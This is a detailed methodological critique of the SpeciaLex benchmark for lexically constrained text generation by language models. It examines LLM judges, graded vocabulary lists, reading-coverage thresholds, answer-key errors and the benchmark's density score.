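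The paper justifies choosing GPT-4 with studies of how well it judges answers in general, but early evidence on rules about words was much less encouraging. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, a benchmark in which a judge chooses which of two replies follows an instruction. As a case study, they added 89 pairs with what they call lexical constraints. In each pair, a weak model's reply satisfied the constraint, and the other reply, usually better written, did not. The instruction stated that the constraint mattered more than quality.

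GPT-4 chose the right reply in 40.4% to 55.6% of cases, depending on the prompt. Guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT did worse than guessing, at 18.5% to 34.3%, most likely because it picked well-written replies even when instructed not to.

These results don't show that GPT-4 was equally bad at judging meaning in SpeciaLex. Only 35 of the 89 pairs concern named words, such as a reply that must contain "order" or end with "consequence". The others concern letters or the number of words or sentences, and Zeng and colleagues don't report a separate score for each kind. A program could check all of them without error. The judge's task in SpeciaLex was also easier in one respect, because it involved answering a single question about one sentence rather than choosing between a compliant reply and an attractive one.

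Newer judges are better but still miss many violations. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 842 instructions and 6,011 replies. Each instruction comes with a checklist of its rules, and the judge decides whether a reply follows each rule. Human annotators supplied most of the correct answers, and programs supplied the rest.

About 75% of the rules in these replies were followed, so a judge could be right most of the time by passing everything. The researchers therefore give separate scores for followed rules and for violations. They use the F1 score, which for violations is

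F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge reports. A judge that marked every rule as followed would have an F1 of roughly 0.85 for followed rules but zero for violations.

| Judge | F1, followed rules | F1, violations | Agreement with the correct ranking of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
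| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge and came fairly close to humans at finding violations, but it was clearly worse at ranking replies. Qwen 2.5 72B looks adequate on followed rules but was little use for finding violations, which matters more to anyone checking whether a manual complies with STE.

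IF-RewardBench has no separate score for rules about words. It groups required and forbidden keywords with topics and structure under "content", and vocabulary with grammar and rhyme under "linguistic". Judges generally did best on numbers and formats, which have explicit standards, and worst on style and on staying in a given role or situation. A rule with a written definition, such as STE's rule for "close", presumably falls between the two in difficulty. Wen and colleagues also found that replies from stronger models were harder to judge, so a judge that worked for the models of 2024 may not be good enough for later ones.

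How a developer uses a judge matters too. When Wen and colleagues turned off the reasoning that GLM-4.6 normally does before answering, its rank correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.284. Taking the majority of five judgments raised it to 0.484. SpeciaLex's prompt told GPT-4 to answer without reasoning, and the paper doesn't mention repeated judgments. Reasoning might not have helped at the time, since asking GPT-4 to reason first lowered its accuracy on the lexical pairs in LLMBar from 46.6% to 40.4%. But anyone repeating SpeciaLex with a current judge should probably let it reason first.

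### Vague rules get high scores

Judge models can also make compliance look better than it is when a rule is vague. Purpura and colleagues published MOSAIC in January 2026 with results for seven models:

| Rule | Checker | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use positive language | GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 100% |
| Use unambiguous language | GPT-4o mini | 99.1% | 100% |
| Avoid unsubstantiated superlatives | GPT-4o mini | 66.0% | 78.6% |
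| Avoid given keywords | Program | 74.8% | 99.9% |

Many of MOSAIC's prompts ask for marketing emails or new product announcements, which would be positive without any instruction. But the forbidden keywords come from lists of words that suit the product. For a smartphone, the list includes "camera", "display" and "battery life", which a model would very likely use if nobody prohibited them. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that models have mastered positive language but struggle to avoid a few words.

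The scoring is also lenient. GPT-4o mini rates each reply from 0 to 10, where 5 means "neutral", and a rating of 5 or more counts as a pass. A reply can therefore pass the rule about positive language without being judged to follow it. The keyword program is lenient too, because it passes a reply that avoids only half of the forbidden words.

Replies score much lower on the rule about superlatives, even though the judge and the cut-off are the same. The rule requires any reply that contains "best" or "greatest" to support the claim with a source the reader can check. Marketing copy often contains such words and rarely cites sources, so failures are common and easy for the judge to detect.

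The two human annotators who checked this judge agreed with each other 94% of the time, but with the judge only 82% and 83% of the time. Their sample of 250 replies covered all the judged rules, so agreement on any one rule could be higher or lower. Still, the judge disagreed with the annotators in about one case in six, so scores of 100% and 99.6% from it can't show that one model is better than another.

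### Checking meaning without a judge

In translation, a program can sometimes check meaning with a string search. French, for example, uses "fermer" for "close" in the sense of shut and "proche" for "close" in the sense of near. If a model translates "Close the valve" with a form of "fermer", it has chosen the right sense. *IFMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for translation under instructions, uses this kind of check. It scores a required glossary term as present or absent, even when the model must choose among several listed translations by sense. It scores vaguer requirements, such as whether the translation fits the background information in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

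SpeciaLex can't use this method because its models write in English, where both senses have the same spelling. But a glossary check could help a company that already translates its manuals. If "close" becomes "proche" in a French translation, either the translator made a mistake or the English sentence used the word in a sense that STE doesn't allow.

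## Audience-level vocabulary: does the word list stand for the reader?

A teacher who asks for a story for A2 readers wants one that A2 readers can understand. A program with a word list can only determine whether the story's words are on the list. Anyone who treats a pass as proof that the story suits its readers relies on an argument like this:

1. All the content words in the story are on the list for A2, which includes the A1 words.
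2. A2 readers know the words on that list.
3. People who know the words in a story can understand it.
4. Therefore, A2 readers can understand this story.

Rejecting a story because it contains unlisted words also assumes that A2 readers don't know those words. Looking words up by spelling assumes that each word has one level, whatever it means in the story. All these assumptions are roughly true, or teachers would have no use for word lists, but they fail often enough to distort a benchmark's scores.

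### How words get their levels

Graded word lists are based on different kinds of evidence. The Oxford 5000 relies on word frequency. The English Vocabulary Profile, which grades each meaning of a word separately, draws mainly on what learners write in Cambridge exams. *EFLLex*, by Dürlich and François, counts words in 1,971 reading texts for learners. These come from textbooks, graded readers and online materials that publishers had already sorted into levels from A1 to C1.

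EFLLex gives a word's frequency at every level instead of assigning the word to a single level. For example, "write" occurs about 935 times per million words in A1 texts and "explore" about 21 times. A beginner may meet both words but is much more likely to know "write".

The resources differ greatly in how many new words they have at each level:

| Level | Oxford 5000 | English Vocabulary Profile | EFLLex |
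|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 897 | 601 | 2,395 |
| A2 | 867 | 925 | 2,478 |
| B1 | 838 | 1,429 | 2,740 |
| B2 | 1,422 | 1,711 | 3,935 |

Up to A2, the Oxford list has 1,764 words, the English Vocabulary Profile has 1,526 and EFLLex has 4,873. A word enters EFLLex if it occurs even once, and 893 of its A1 words occur only once. The English Vocabulary Profile is smaller partly because it covers the words that learners use, and people understand more words than they use. A checker based on the Profile would probably reject some stories that A2 learners could read, while a checker that accepted every EFLLex word would pass some that they couldn't.

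Textbook counts also depend on which topics the textbooks cover. In EFLLex, "cat" has a frequency of 3 per million at A1 and 203 at A2, although most beginners surely know the word. The A1 texts contain only 34,422 words, so a few more stories about pets could have changed the A1 frequency.

For children who grow up with English, researchers often use age-of-acquisition ratings. *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (Valentini, Weber and colleagues, 2023) used ratings for over 31,000 words, each the average of many people's estimates of the age at which the word is learned. Such ratings aren't interchangeable with CEFR levels, because young children and foreign learners know different words. The Oxford list has "engineer" and "government" at A2 but "nightmare" at B2. This order suits an adult taking an English course, but a five-year-old probably learns "nightmare"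 first. SpeciaLex nevertheless uses the Oxford levels to grade children's stories.

### Readers do not learn words in list order

If every word has one level, then everyone at that level should know all its words, as Dürlich and François point out. Real learners have gaps. Laufer (2021), in *Lexical Thresholds and Alleged Threats to Validity*, printed the test results of ten college students who were learning English. The test had 30 words from each of five frequency bands: the thousand most common word families, the next thousand, and so on. (A word family is a word together with its inflected and derived forms, such as "evaluate", "evaluated" and "evaluation".)

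Each of the ten students missed 3 to 5 of the 30 words in the second band. Yet they each knew 5 to 23 of the 30 words in the fifth band, and three of them knew more from the fifth band than from the fourth. These are frequency bands, not CEFR levels, but designers of graded lists also rely heavily on frequency, so the same pattern probably holds for those lists.

Readers can also understand words they have never learned. Someone who knows "evaluate" may well understand "evaluation". According to Laufer, learners with a vocabulary of 5,000 word families knew 85% of the derived words in one test, while those with 2,000 to 3,000 knew 50 to 60%. A checker that treats derived words like "evaluation" as unlisted would therefore be too strict for advanced readers and right about half the time for weaker ones.

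Using common words also doesn't guarantee that a text matches its audience's vocabulary. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (Woloszyn and Gagl, 2025) compared 1,922 picture-story descriptions by German schoolchildren with descriptions by GPT-4 models told to answer as a child of 9.6 years, the children's average age. The children used 6,364 distinct words, while the first set of model texts contained only 3,855, although those texts were longer. The models relied more on common words, while the children's most frequent long words included "Hundefutter" (dog food) and "Steckbriefe" (wanted posters).

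Some of this gap is unsurprising, since 251 children will vary more than a single model and the children had discussed the pictures before writing. Still, a general frequency list would probably rank "Steckbriefe" as a hard word, though these nine-year-olds understood it and used it in their own writing.

### One word, several levels

*CEFR-Annotated WordNet* (Kikuchi, Ono and colleagues, 2025) adds CEFR levels to WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. In one of its examples, "bank" is at A1 in "She works in a bank" and at B2 in "These flowers grow on river banks".

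They had GPT-4o rate how similar each WordNet definition of a word was to each English Vocabulary Profile definition of the same word, from 1 (the same meaning) to 7. If the rating was 1 or 2, they gave the WordNet meaning the level of the matching entry. This produced levels for 10,644 meanings of 5,645 words. Some meanings matched more than one entry, so they have more than one level.

Nobody checked a sample of these labels by hand. Kikuchi and colleagues tested them indirectly by training models to predict a word's level from the sentence around it. Models trained with the new labels did about as well as models trained with the original English Vocabulary Profile labels. The best model, trained on both, reached an average F1 score of 0.81 across the six levels. This is good evidence that most of the new labels agree with the profile. It doesn't show that the profile is right about what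 learners know, and Dürlich and François mention a concern that exam answers may not represent learners in general.

A model could pick the meaning that fits the sentence, and a program could then look up the level of that meaning, as with the English Vocabulary Profile. The model would sometimes pick the wrong meaning, but a checker that ignores meaning will always get "bank" wrong in one of the two sentences.

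### Where the 95% rule comes from

Some of the audience tasks in SpeciaLex allow 5% of the content words to be beyond the target level. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi justify this allowance by claiming that readers must know at least 95% of a text's content words. They cite Batia Laufer (1989) and Marcella Hu and Paul Nation (2000), but neither study quite supports the claim.

In the 1989 study, learners underlined the words they didn't know in an academic text, and Laufer corrected the results with a translation test. Knowing 95% of the running words, counting repeats, best separated learners who passed a reading test from those who failed. But the pass mark was only 55%, the lowest passing grade at the university. Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe (2011), in *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension*, call this standard "very modest". Laufer now describes 95% as the minimum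 and 98% as the optimum.

Hu and Nation (2000), in *Unknown vocabulary density and reading comprehension*, gave 66 students one of four versions of a short story. They replaced some of the rarer words with nonsense words, so that readers could know at most 80%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the text. Adequate comprehension meant at least 12 right answers out of 14 on a multiple-choice test and a set score on a written summary of what the reader remembered. Nobody reached this standard at 80%, a few did at 90%, and about 35 to 41% did at 95%, depending on the test.

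Most readers with 95% coverage did not understand the story well enough. Nation (2006), in *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed For Reading and Listening?*, explains that the better-known figure of 98% came from fitting a regression model to the results. None of the students had read a version with 98% coverage. Nation, like Laufer, measures coverage in running words.

The difference between running words and content words matters. Take a text of 200 words, 100 of which are content words, and a reader who doesn't know five of the content words but knows everything else. The reader knows 95 of the 100 content words, or 95%. But the reader also knows 195 of all 200 words, or 97.5%. In general, if all the unknown words are content words,

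coverage of all words = 1 − s × (1 − coverage of content words),

where s is the share of the text's words that are content words. Here s is 0.5, so the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975.

The same text shows how the three rules compare:

| Rule | Unknown words allowed | Coverage of all words | Coverage of content words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of all words | 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 95% of content words | 5 | 97.5% | 95% |
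| 98% of all words | 4 | 98% | 96% |

By this calculation, the rule in SpeciaLex is twice as strict as Laufer's 95% and nearly as strict as Hu and Nation's 98%. If only 40% of the words were content words, the SpeciaLex rule would match the 98% rule. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi seem to have chosen a sensible rule by chance.

### Is there a threshold at all?

Later studies make any fixed percentage look doubtful. Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025), in *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, gave Hu and Nation's story and multiple-choice test to 94 advanced learners, and added a version with 98% coverage:

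| Coverage of all words | Average score | Readers who scored at least 55% | At least 70% | At least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 86% | 59% | 23% |
| 95% | 74% | 96% | 82% | 27% |
| 98% | 82% | 89% | 82% | 61% |
| 100% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 91% |

The coverage that readers need depends on the pass mark. Coverage of 90% is enough for most readers to reach a pass mark of 55%, like Laufer's, but even at 98% coverage, 39% of readers fall below a pass mark of 85%, like Hu and Nation's.

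The average scores at 90%, 95% and 98% coverage did not differ significantly, and coverage explained only 11% of the variation in scores among those three groups. This doesn't show that these differences in coverage have no effect, because each group had only 22 to 28 readers, the averages rose with each increase in coverage, and more than twice as many readers reached the 85% mark at 98% coverage as at 95%.

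In a much larger study, Schmitt and colleagues had already tested 661 learners from eight countries on two unaltered articles, one about climate and one about exercise in mice. They used a long vocabulary test to estimate how many of the words in the articles each person knew. Comprehension rose fairly steadily as the share of words they knew went from 90% to 100%, with no sudden improvement at any point. Schmitt and colleagues still favoured 98% as a target for academic texts.

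In *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension* (2023), Kremmel, Indrarathne and colleagues repeated Hu and Nation's experiment with 104 adults in Sri Lanka and could not fully reproduce the results. Webb and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Laufer in which readers of the same story scored 81% or 82% at all three coverage levels from 90% to 98%. The readers had to work out the meanings of unknown words as they read, which probably helped them.

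A benchmark builder needs some cut-off, and 95% of content words is a reasonable one, but a story can be easy enough at 94% or too hard at 96%.

### Knowing every word is not enough

When Hu and Nation replaced no words, only 10 of 17 readers reached the standard on both tests. In the study by Schmitt and colleagues, readers who knew all the words answered 63% of the questions correctly on one article and 77% on the other.

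A text that uses only beginners' words can still be hard to read, partly because of its grammar. In "The boy the man the dog followed knew left", even fluent readers have to work out that the boy left, that the man knew the boy and that the dog followed the man. Background knowledge and fixed phrases also matter. One story in SpeciaLex is about a boy who learns chess and "soon got the hang of it". A reader who knows "hang" only from hanging up a coat may not understand the phrase, and a checker that looks up single words can't detect the problem.

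Readers can also understand a text without knowing all of its words. In the experiment by Webb and colleagues, 23% of the readers who knew 90% of the words still got at least 85% of the answers right. Readers can guess what words mean from the context, and many words don't matter much to the story.

### Most preschool books fail the test too

Valentini and colleagues tested model-written stories and published books against a strict rule that every word must have an age-of-acquisition rating of 6 or below. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Vicuna for 250 stories each. Some prompts specified a preschooler or a child aged three, four or five, and others asked only for a children's story, but none of the 750 stories met the rule.

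The test's design probably explains the zero. Each prompt also required five specific words with ratings between 6 and 9, because the stories were meant to teach them. The measure, as stated, doesn't exempt these words, so a story that followed the prompt would almost always fail.

Valentini and colleagues had a collection of 1,026 picture books for children aged two to five, including *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, and only 4.78% of them (about 49 books) passed. The hardest word in each book had an average rating of 8.87. For the stories that ChatGPT wrote for a four-year-old, the average was slightly lower, at 8.76, even though these stories were supposed to contain harder words.

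The word ratings hardly support Valentini and colleagues' conclusion that the models couldn't limit their vocabulary to suit young children. The average rating across all words was 4.60 for the books and between 4.62 and 4.81 for the models. The models did, however, score at least 17% worse than the books on every readability formula.

It is also hard to believe that 95% of these books are unsuitable for preschoolers. The average book has about 490 words, and a single word rated above 6 is enough to fail it. Some five-year-olds may know a word whose average rating is just above 6. Preschool books also have pictures, adults often read them aloud, and children are supposed to learn new words from them. The rule of "no word above the reader's level" is too strict for this audience, whoever writes the story.

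### Checking stories: what would a constant answer score?

The table shows how five of the 14 models did on the checking and identification tasks for audience levels, which SpeciaLex again scores by exact match with the key:

| Model | Are all the content words within the level? | Are 95% within the level? | List the words beyond the level | Name the story's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
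| BLOOM 1B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

BLOOM 1B, one of the smallest and weakest models in the benchmark, beat GPT-4o at checking whether a story was within the level. The most likely explanation is that most of the correct answers are YES and BLOOM 1B nearly always answered YES. If 45 of the 53 correct answers in the first task are YES, a program that always answered YES would score 0.85, much higher than GPT-4o's 0.62.

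This is an inference, because Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi don't report how many of the correct answers are YES, but several details are consistent with it. All three worked examples printed for this task have the answer YES. BLOOM 1B also scored exactly 0.50 on both checking tasks with STE, another sign that it gave the same answer every time. And if about 84% of the correct answers are YES, a model that always answered NO would score close to Llama 2 70B's 0.15 on the 95% task.

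One of the examples suggests why YES might be so common. According to the key, all the content words in a story about a girl who wants to try broccoli and a friend who feels envious are within B2. The B2 list has only about 4,000 words, and it would be surprising if they included "broccoli" and "envious". Perhaps the script that made the key ignored words missing from the Oxford list. If so, the answer to every C1 item would be YES, because C1 permits the whole list.

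Llama 3 8B may have done better than a constant answer. If 45 answers are YES, it got six more right than a program that always printed YES. But these two tasks contribute a lot to its first place on the audience tasks and to the paper's conclusion that smaller models do better on them. That conclusion needs a test with equal numbers of YES and NO answers, or at least a report of what a constant answer would score.

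### Hard words and levels: are the answer keys right?

When asked to list exactly the words beyond a story's level, all 14 models scored between 0.00 and 0.04, so none got more than two of the 55 items right. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi found that models often gave only one to three words when the answer key had five or six, and that they included words within the level.

The answer keys are odd, though. The key for a story about a broken window lists "back", "found", "whoever" and "house" as beyond B1 but omits "culprit" and "siblings", which are in the same story. For the chess story, the listed words include "back" and "time". Teachers would expect a B1 learner to know "house" and "time", so a model that answered sensibly would fail.

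The script probably made these mistakes because it looked up words by their spelling. "House" can also be a verb meaning to give someone a place to live, "time" can mean to measure how long something takes, and "found" can mean to establish. If the script used the level of the rarer meaning, it would have counted these words as too hard. "Culprit" and "siblings" may be missing, and "broccoli" seems to have passed, because none of them is on the Oxford list at any level.

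Names also cause errors. A key for A2 lists "spot" as beyond the level, but in that story Spot is only the name of a dog.

Exact matching makes things worse because a model that finds four of five hard words gets the same score as one that finds none. Measuring precision and recall for individual words would be fairer, but only after someone had corrected the answer keys.

The keys for whole stories are just as strange. A story in which a girl named Sue frees a bug from a spider's web and finds a box of toys is supposedly at C1, and so is one about two children who swing on a rope and eat cookies. A story about a dog that loses its toy trumpet is supposedly at B2. A single word may have determined the level in each case. In the rope story, that word would most likely be "mill", since the rope hangs from one. In the bug story, the script may have confused the girl's name with the verb "sue",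 as it apparently did with Spot.

Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi say that models guess too low on this task, for example A1 or A2 when the correct level is B2. The models' answers did differ consistently from the keys. Ten of the 14 models scored 0.15 or less, which is lower than the score of about 0.20 expected from choosing one of the five levels at random. But a model that gives A2 for the story about the trumpet may be closer to the correct level than the key is. Language teachers could settle which is right by grading the 53 stories without seeing the keys or the models' answers.

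## What a vocabulary-density score measures

In the remaining four audience tasks in SpeciaLex, the model either rewrites a given story for a CEFR level or writes a new one of 10 to 15 sentences on a topic such as "bug". Both kinds of task again come in a 100% and a 95% version. An exact-match key is no use here because many different stories could be right, so Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi wrote a script that calculates a density score:

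density = permitted content words / all words.

A content word is permitted if it is on the Oxford list for the target level or a lower one. According to the paper, a score closer to 1.0 is better.

The rule in the prompt is about a different fraction, content-word coverage:

coverage = permitted content words / all content words.

Function words count in the denominator of the density score but not in coverage. Adding or removing them therefore changes a story's score without changing whether it obeys the rule.

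### A story that breaks the rule can score higher

Suppose two models each write a story of 100 words:

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 100 | 100 |
| Content words | 50 | 70 |
| Permitted content words | 50 | 60 |
| Coverage | 100% | 86% |
| Density | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Story A obeys both versions of the rule, while Story B breaks both because ten of its 70 content words are too hard. Story B still scores higher because it has more content words in total.

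The two measures are related by

density = s × coverage,

where s is again the share of content words in the text. For Story A, this gives 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, and for Story B it gives 0.70 × 0.857 = 0.60. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so density can't exceed s. Story A could not have scored more than 0.50 however easy its words were.

Only a text with no function words can score 1.0. "Big girls eat cold fish" scores 1.0 for A1 readers, while "The big girls eat the cold fish" scores 0.71, although all the content words in both sentences are at A1. Function words make up roughly half of ordinary English text, so a model that obeyed the rule perfectly and wrote normal English would score about 0.5.

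### Does a repeated word count again?

The paper describes the score in two ways. In the main text, the script adds up the "unique" content words on the list. The formula in the appendix adds up every content word in the text that is on the list, and its explanation doesn't mention uniqueness. The difference matters as soon as a word occurs twice:

> The girl ate the big fish. The big fish ate the girl.

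This text has 12 words. If every occurrence counts, eight of them are permitted content words and the density is 0.67. If each permitted word counts only once, there are four ("girl", "ate", "big" and "fish") and the density is 0.33. The first sentence alone scores 0.67 either way.

Counting each word once would make scores fall as stories get longer, because a growing share of the words would be repeats. It would also penalize deliberate repetition, which is common in writing for beginners. A story that kept calling a dog "the dog" would score lower than one that switched to "the pet" and "the animal", even if all three nouns were on the list. The paper also doesn't specify whether "eat" and "ate" would count as one word or two.

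Neither reading fits the published scores well. The prompts for open generation include a model answer about a girl named Sue who rescues a bug, and they present all its content words as within C1. By a hand count, about 78 of its 161 words are content words, so its density is at most about 0.48, or about 0.32 if each word counts once. Yet all but one of the models scored between 0.65 and 0.72 on these tasks. To reach such scores under the published formula, their stories would need a much higher share of content words than the example, which seems unlikely for children's stories.

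The script may therefore count something that the paper doesn't describe. For example, it may not filter out function words. The Oxford list includes prepositions such as "above" and "across" at A1, so a script that looked up every word would count these and give higher scores. That would also explain why the paper treats 1.0 as the ideal. The score would be close to coverage of all words, which is a more sensible measure but still not the share that the rule specifies. Anyone who wants to reuse the scores could first check this by running the released script on a few short texts, such as the one about the fish. The published formula is the only exact definition in the paper, so any judgement of the score has to start from it.

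### Almost every model gets the same score

Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi tested 14 models on 53 stories for each rewriting task and 100 topics for each open generation task. The table shows seven of them:

| Model | Rewriting, 100% | Rewriting, 95% | Open generation, 100% | Open generation, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
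| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| BLOOM 7B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Thirteen of the 14 models score between 0.65 and 0.72, although they range from Gemma 2B to the far more capable GPT-4o. The exception is Gemma 7B, which scored 0.02 on both checking tasks with stories, so it most likely failed to produce usable output.

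On the open generation task with the 100% rule, BLOOM 7B scored 0.72 and GPT-4o scored 0.65. These published scores fit two explanations equally well. One is that 72% of the words in both models' stories were content words, in which case BLOOM 7B had perfect coverage and GPT-4o had only 90%. The other is that both models obeyed the rule perfectly and GPT-4o used a higher proportion of function words.

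The 100% and 95% versions produced almost identical scores, never more than 0.01 apart for any model. This isn't evidence that the models ignored the percentage, because a story in which all the words are permitted also meets the "at least 95%" requirement, and the printed prompts for the two versions contain the same worked examples. Even if a model's stories had exactly 100% and exactly 95% coverage, the scores would differ only slightly. For example, if half the words were content words, density would drop from 0.50 to 0.475.

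The results lack a baseline, so a score of 0.71 can't show that the instruction had any effect. In the rewriting tasks, a model that returned the original story unchanged would still get a density score, possibly close to 0.70. In open generation, running the same prompts without a CEFR level would provide a baseline for each model.

### Are open models really better?

Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi conclude that open models do better than commercial ones on these four tasks, averaging 0.70 against 0.68. They recommend open models such as Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and BLOOM 7B as a first choice for this kind of writing, even for people who have access to commercial models.

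The averages depend on which open models were included. Llama 3 70B, cited as an example of the higher average, has the same four scores as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average for all 12 open models is 0.64, below the commercial average because of Gemma 7B. Without Gemma 7B, it is 0.69. An average of 0.70 must come from a narrower selection, such as the Llama 2 and BLOOM models.

The paper reports t = 0.021 for the difference and calls it significant. A t value that small would indicate practically no difference, so 0.021 is probably the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none.

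Even if the 0.02 advantage is real, it amounts to two more permitted content words per 100 words of text, which a model could achieve by occasionally writing "Sue quickly found the treasure" instead of "Sue found the treasure". The advantage also occurs only in open generation, where models choose their own sentences. In rewriting, where the original story largely determines the content, no open model scored above the 0.71 of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One would expect this pattern if the score mostly reflected writing style. The results give no reason to prefer or avoid an open model for graded stories.

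The density scores also distort the benchmark's overall ranking for audience tasks. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi average them with the accuracy scores for checking and identification, although 1.0 is a realistic goal only for accuracy. A model that made no mistakes and wrote stories in which half the words were content words would average 0.75. Because the four density scores are nearly the same for almost every model, the ranking depends on the other four. Llama 3 8B beat GPT-4o 0.62 to 0.53, and about two thirds of that lead came from the checking tasks, in which a program that always answered YES would probably have done well. Most of the rest of the lead came from naming the story's level.

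### Easy texts, names and single hard words

Even with the right denominator, the score would not detect text that is too simple for its target level. The permitted lists are cumulative, so every word on the A1 list is also on the C1 list. "The girl ate a big cake" therefore has a density of 0.67 and coverage of 100% at every level from A1 to C1. A teacher who asked for a C1 story to stretch an advanced class could get one written entirely for beginners, and it would score perfectly by either measure. Raising the target level for a fixed text can never lower its score, so an average over all the levels may mainly reflect how many items had easy targets.

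Names can shift the score by as much as the difference between models. In the 161-word story about the bug, the girl's name, "Sue", occurs nine times. If the script treats it as a name, it counts only in the denominator. If the script counts it as the verb "sue", as seems to have happened in the answer keys, and that verb is on the list for the target level, the density rises by 9/161, or about 0.06. A name like "Mia" would not cause this increase.

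Inflections cause a similar problem. "They eat cake and laugh" has three permitted content words out of five at A1, for a density of 0.60. "They ate cake and laughed" should score the same, but if the script matches only exact forms, it counts only "cake" and gives 0.20. A model that wrote its stories in the past tense would then score lower than one that used the present. The paper doesn't mention lemmatization, which would convert "ate" to "eat" before the script looked it up.

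One very hard word barely changes an average. If a model replaces one permitted word in Story A with "bureaucracy", a C1 word, the density falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Coverage falls to 98%, so the story still meets the 95% rule for A1 readers. The drop would be the same if the word were "asleep", which is only one level above A1, and it doesn't depend on how important the word is to the plot.

No fixed density score can serve as a pass mark for the rule. Coverage of 95% corresponds to a density of 0.95 × s, which is 0.475 when half the words are content words and 0.665 when 70% are. With a pass mark of 0.60, Story B would pass and Story A would fail, while both would pass at 0.475. A model's average density is even less informative because it doesn't show how many stories obeyed the rule.

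### What the score can still show

Coverage is always at least as high as density, because a text can't have more content words than total words. If a script that follows the formula gives a story a density of 0.65, at least 65% of the story's content words are permitted. That isn't enough to show that the story meets a 95% rule, but it does show that the story isn't written mostly in hard words.

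The score can also show a change between two drafts if the writer replaces words one for one. Suppose a 100-word draft has 50 content words, 40 of them permitted. Its density is 0.40 and its coverage is 80%. If the writer swaps eight of the ten other content words for permitted ones, density rises to 0.48 and coverage to 96%. Density rises half as much as coverage because content words make up half of both drafts.

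Real simplification often changes that share, because writers explain a hard term in several short words. In an example from *Right at My Level*, which tests models on rewriting texts for language learners, the original begins "Pigeon photography is an aerial photography technique", and the A2 version begins "Pigeon photography is a way of taking photos from the air". Suppose "aerial" were the only content word above the target level. The original would have four permitted content words out of seven words in all, a density of 0.57. The simpler version would have six out of eleven, or 0.55. The density would fall slightly even though coverage had risen from 80% to 100%.

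Comparing the density scores of two drafts is therefore reliable only when both have about the same share of content words. The easy remedy is to publish three counts for each text: permitted content words, all content words and total words. Anyone could then calculate density, coverage and the pass rate.

### Measures that match the rule

Content-word coverage is the obvious alternative because it is the fraction the rule describes. A benchmark can apply the threshold to each story and report the share of stories that pass. But for any text with fewer than 20 content words, the 95% threshold allows no hard words, which makes it the same as a 100% threshold. With 19 content words, for example, a single violation lowers coverage to 94.7%.

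*Right at My Level* uses this kind of coverage but sets no pass mark. Its script lemmatizes the text and removes function words and names. For English, it checks for listed phrases before looking up single words. It counts every occurrence of a word, and if a word has several levels, it uses the lowest. This stops it from rating "house" as a hard word because of its rarer use as a verb, but it also gives the "bank" of a river the level of the "bank" where people keep money.

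The researchers asked models to rewrite Wikipedia articles for a named level while keeping all the information. The table shows the average coverage for English:

| Text | All six levels | A1 and A2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 58.3% | 28.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.2 | 71.0% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 59.1% |
| Rewritten by Qwen3-4B | 72.6% | 50.4% |
| Rewritten by Qwen3-4B after training | 81.6% | 66.9% |

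At A1 alone, the originals averaged 20.2% and GPT-5.2's versions 45.1%. Coverage therefore clearly distinguishes the rewritten articles from the originals, a baseline comparison that SpeciaLex lacks. It also distinguishes between models better than density does in SpeciaLex, although encyclopedia articles leave far more room for differences than children's stories do.

None of these averages is near 95%, partly because nobody could retell a whole encyclopedia article in beginners' words without leaving anything out. The script also counts every unlisted word as too hard, and no list is complete. The researchers therefore warn against treating the scores as absolute values. Gaps in the list matter less in training, where the reward for vocabulary is the coverage of the rewritten text minus that of the original. If the model keeps a word that is missing from the list by mistake, the word lowers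 both figures.

The out-of-vocabulary rate is the share of all the words in a text that are not on the permitted list. If every function word is on the list, the rate equals s × (1 − coverage). For Story B, this is 0.70 × 0.143, or 10%. Unlike with density, a text that obeys the 100% rule always scores zero. Above zero, the rate still depends on the number of function words. Adding 100 function words to Story B would halve its rate to 5% without removing any of its ten hard words. The measure suits thresholds for all running words, such as the 95% and 98% figures from reading research, but not a 95% rule for content words.

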